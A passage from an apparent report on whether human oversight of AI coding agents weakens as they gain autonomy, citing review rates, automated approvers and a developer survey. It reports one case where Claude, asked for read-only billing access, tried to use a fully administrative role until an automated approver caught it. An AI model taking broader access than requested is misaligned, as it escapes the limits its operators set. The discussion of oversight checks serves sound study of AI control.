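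Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. On public GitHub projects, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to be reviewed by February 2026, which supports DeepMind's premise if the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. But one team at OpenAI merges agents' code without requiring anyone to read it. Reviewing agents' and employees' changes at the same rate might not be enough anyway, because an agent that makes ten times as many changes as an employee would also have ten times as many go unread.

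Trębacz and colleagues write that agents should one day have the same permissions as employees, but that "we do not live in that future today". They add in a footnote that the far future in which this might happen could begin as soon as late 2026.

### Does the effort go into better checks?

The most optimistic view is that oversight isn't thinning, because people are moving their effort from tedious approvals to checks that work better. Resilient Cyber takes this view, calling the extra interruptions by experienced Claude Code users "a deliberate shift in oversight strategy".

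Vendors have clearly moved some of the effort of review into automated checks. Anthropic now gives its automated approver the project's version control state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and checks whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. Few people would look up either before pressing "yes". In one case at the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The approver caught the mismatch, which a hurried person could easily have missed.

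Individual developers, by contrast, do not seem to make up for giving agents more autonomy by reviewing actions more closely or adding safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in each of 11 activities with how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. More autonomy went with more of these approvals in 48 of the 77 combinations, and it did not clearly go with fewer in any of them. They also found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards such as restricted access in any of 110 combinations.

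With about 200 respondents, the survey could have missed a weak relationship. It also couldn't measure how well people watched an agent as it ran. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that some developers may have shifted their attention from approving to watching. For now, the claim that effort moves to better checks is well supported where a vendor builds the new check, but has little support where users must do something extra.

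Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that better tools are part of the answer, but they object that explanations and logs help only people who still have the attention and skill to use them. This is a good argument against giving a tired reviewer a longer prompt. It is weaker against a sandbox or an automatic approver, which can stop a command without the developer's attention.

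An employer could find out how developers use the time that automatic approval saves, which was about 50 minutes a day for the developer in the earlier worked example. If a team's code reviews take longer after the switch, or its engineers start to narrow their agents' access rights, some of that time has gone into other checks, but not if they just run a second agent.
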